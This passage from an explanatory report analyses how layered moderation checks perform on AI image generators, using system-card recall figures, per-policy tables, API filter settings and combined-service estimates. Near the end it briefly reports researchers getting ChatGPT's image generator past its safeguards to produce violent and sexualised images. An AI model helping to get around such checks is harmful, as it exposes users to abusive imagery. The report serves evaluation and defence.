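The system card also reports that 99.1% of the outputs in standard mode were safe. This figure covers all 3,112 generated images, including the 2,427 that were harmless, while the 96.1% covers only the 685 violating ones. Without any checks, 78.0% of the outputs would still have counted as safe.

The share of all images that are harmful and get through is:

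share harmful × (1 − combined recall)

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that were harmful | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Harmful images missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safe output with no checks | 78.0% | 93.3% |

In thinking mode, the checks missed about three times as large a share of harmful images, but the final result was almost the same because the generator made fewer of them. The safe-output figure therefore depends on the generator as much as on the checks. If a generator produced harmful images from half of such prompts, checks with 96.1% recall would miss harmful images amounting to about 2% of all outputs.

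### ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports whether each test prompt ended in a safe image, a block or a harmful image that the user would have seen. Harmful images would have reached the user for 1.09% of prompts with the Sunburst model and 1.41% with the faster Flare model, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Neither new model's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that either is safer on this measure.

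In April, the figure for Images 2.0 in standard mode was 0.87%. The change from counting images to counting prompts doesn't explain the difference from September, because the April test in standard mode produced one image per prompt. OpenAI gives no explanation, but warns that the September results apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the versions of the models and safeguards it tested. Most likely, one or more of these changed between the tests, or the grading did. Comparing the April figure for Images 2.0 with the September figure for Sunburst, 1.09%, would wrongly suggest that Sunburst did worse.

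The results also vary by policy area. The table shows four of the nine areas for Sunburst. The last column is the number of blocked prompts divided by the number of all prompts that didn't end in a safe image.

| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown | Share of unsafe outcomes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
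| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The last column only roughly corresponds to combined recall, since some blocked prompts might have produced harmless images, but it suggests that the safeguards are weakest on wrongdoing. That category may include pictures like the shed diagram, which are harmful because of how someone could use them. The safeguards stopped nearly all the sexual content, even though prompts for it rarely led to a safe picture.

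The samples behind these percentages are small. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with a set of 245 prompts. If that is the sample size, the safeguards blocked 25 of 32 unsafe outcomes, and the true share blocked could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 89%. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. The rate of harmful images in that area was 2.56% for Images 2.0 and zero for both new models, but this may be a difference of one picture.

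OpenAI released a newer model, Images 2.6, in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for it. The figures for 2.0 and 2.5 are therefore better evidence of how the checks work together than of how the current product performs.

### How far OpenAI's results apply elsewhere

Like the Sora 2 results, these figures describe safeguards OpenAI built for its own generator, not its free moderation API. That API caught only 30% of the sexual images in the test of 1,500 pictures, so a developer who adds it to another generator shouldn't expect 96% recall.

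The grader and the checks may also miss the same harmful images. Taking the consensus of ten judgements reduces the grader's random errors, but not errors it makes consistently on a particular kind of image. A harmful image that both the grader and the checks miss counts as safe and is left out of the recall calculation. If 1% of the 2,427 images graded as harmless were actually harmful and the checks missed them all, the number of misses would rise from 27 to 51 and combined recall would fall to about 93%. Having people label a random sample of the images graded as harmless would show whether this is a problem.

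OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke violations, so ordinary use should produce a much smaller share of harmful images, but the number could still be large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If one in 10,000 came from a prompt like those in the tests, and 1% of those got past the checks, users would receive 4,000 harmful images a week.

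Neither card shows how many legitimate requests the safeguards block, so the high recall could come partly from strict checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covered an earlier image generator, did track over-refusal.

In the tests for Images 2.0, an expert also found that, in limited cases, images with biological information were accurate enough that they could help a novice do something dangerous. OpenAI responded by writing a policy specifically for such images, which its other policies might not have covered, and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. It tested the model on 772 images and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards, but it didn't publish the figures.

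Independent results for other companies' image generators are much worse. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a benchmark of harmful image requests. Its project page lists safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 99%, because the prompts and definitions of harm differ. Nano Banana Pro alters prompts to produce safer pictures, while Seedream relies on blocking, so a request that gets past its filters tends to produce a very harmful image.

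### What customers of the image API get

Developers who use OpenAI's image models through its API get some of this protection automatically. According to its developer guide, *Image generation*, OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images. For the GPT Image models, developers can choose how strict the filtering is. The default, "auto", is meant to limit some kinds of content that may be unsuitable for younger users, and "low" is less restrictive. OpenAI documents no other values, so developers cannot use this setting to turn the filtering off or make it stricter than the default. An app for young children may therefore need its own checks.

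When OpenAI blocks a request, the API returns an error that may include whether the problem was in the input or the output, along with broad categories such as violence or harassment. The error doesn't include scores, so the developer can't set a separate threshold for each harm. OpenAI suggests keeping the message to the user general and using the details for logs and support. It also advises against automatically resubmitting a blocked request unchanged.

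The system cards don't specify which filter setting OpenAI used in its tests, and the guide doesn't say whether API customers get the same checks as ChatGPT users. The results for Sunburst and Flare are the closest evidence for API customers, because developers can call both models by name. But an app that chooses the "low" filter setting could show its users more harmful images than the model's system card suggests.

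The choice of interface may matter too. An app can send prompts straight to an image model, or have a general language model call the image model as a tool. In the second case, the language model might decline a harmful request or make it safer before an image is generated. OpenAI hasn't published figures that compare the two. Developers should also be careful with a feature that displays up to three partial images during generation. OpenAI's cards describe a check on the final image, so it isn't clear whether the partial ones are checked the same way before they are shown.

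The filters can also block too much. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the API kept rejecting a request on the "low" setting, although ChatGPT always produced the image. The developer had asked for six images and got only an error. In other cases, the API returned fewer images than requested without giving a reason. One person's report can't show how often this happens, but a program that requests several images should count how many it gets back.

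OpenAI recommends sending an anonymous identifier for each user with every request. This presumably helps it trace repeated abuse to one person instead of treating the whole app as the source. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterward for signs of biological misuse and sometimes suspends accounts. Suspension can stop a persistent user but can't take back a picture the user has already received.

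### Layers built from purchased services

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much harmful content a combination of purchased moderation services catches in a working product. Vendors recommend such combinations anyway. For example, WaveSpeed's *GPT Image 2 API Guide* advises developers to send users' prompts to OpenAI's free moderation API before sending them to the image model. The guide says this stops most rule-breaking requests before the developer pays for an image, but it gives no measured catch rate.

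EmpirioLabs, which resells access to OpenAI's image model, adds an automated check after each image is generated. Its *GPT Image 2* says the company doesn't return images that the check flags as explicit. Customers still pay for those images because they have already been generated. The check may catch sexual pictures that OpenAI's filters have missed, but it would not help with the shed diagram.

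In the test of 1,500 generated images, the researchers measured OpenAI's moderation API and Amazon Rekognition separately and didn't report how often both missed the same image. The services' combined recall must still be at least that of the better one alone, and no more than the sum of the two.

| Harm | Lowest possible combined recall | If misses are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
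| Sexual content | 71% | 80% | 100% |
| Violence | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Hate | 7% | 11% | 11% |

Combining OpenAI's service with Rekognition could be very useful for catching violence or nearly pointless, depending on how much the images they catch overlap. For hate, even the best possible result is poor, because OpenAI's service doesn't check images for it. Using both services would also bring in most of Rekognition's false alarms.

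Developers can measure the overlap on their own content by running every check on the same labelled items, even those the first check has already flagged, and counting the harmful items that every check misses. Reading those missed items is often more useful than knowing the combined recall. If most of them involve the same kind of harm, the next check should cover it. If they have little in common and scored just below a threshold, a lower threshold may be enough.

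### A failure in a deployed product

CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a BBC report that researchers got ChatGPT's image generator to produce violent and sexualised pictures with prompts that did not explicitly ask for them. This happened even though OpenAI had added safeguards after an earlier disclosure in January 2026. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's safeguards could fail to prevent sexualised images of real people.

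In the case the BBC reported, the input check may have had little to detect in the prompts, as with the card about Uncle Bob's fall. OpenAI has used image classifiers since it launched the GPT-4o generator in 2025, so an output check was probably in place and failed to stop the pictures. The BBC's report doesn't show how often this happens, and a few such failures are consistent with the high recall in OpenAI's own tests.

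A developer who followed WaveSpeed's advice would have added a second check on the prompt, which would probably have missed the problem too. A second check on the generated image would have been more likely to catch it, unless it had the same weakness as the first check.
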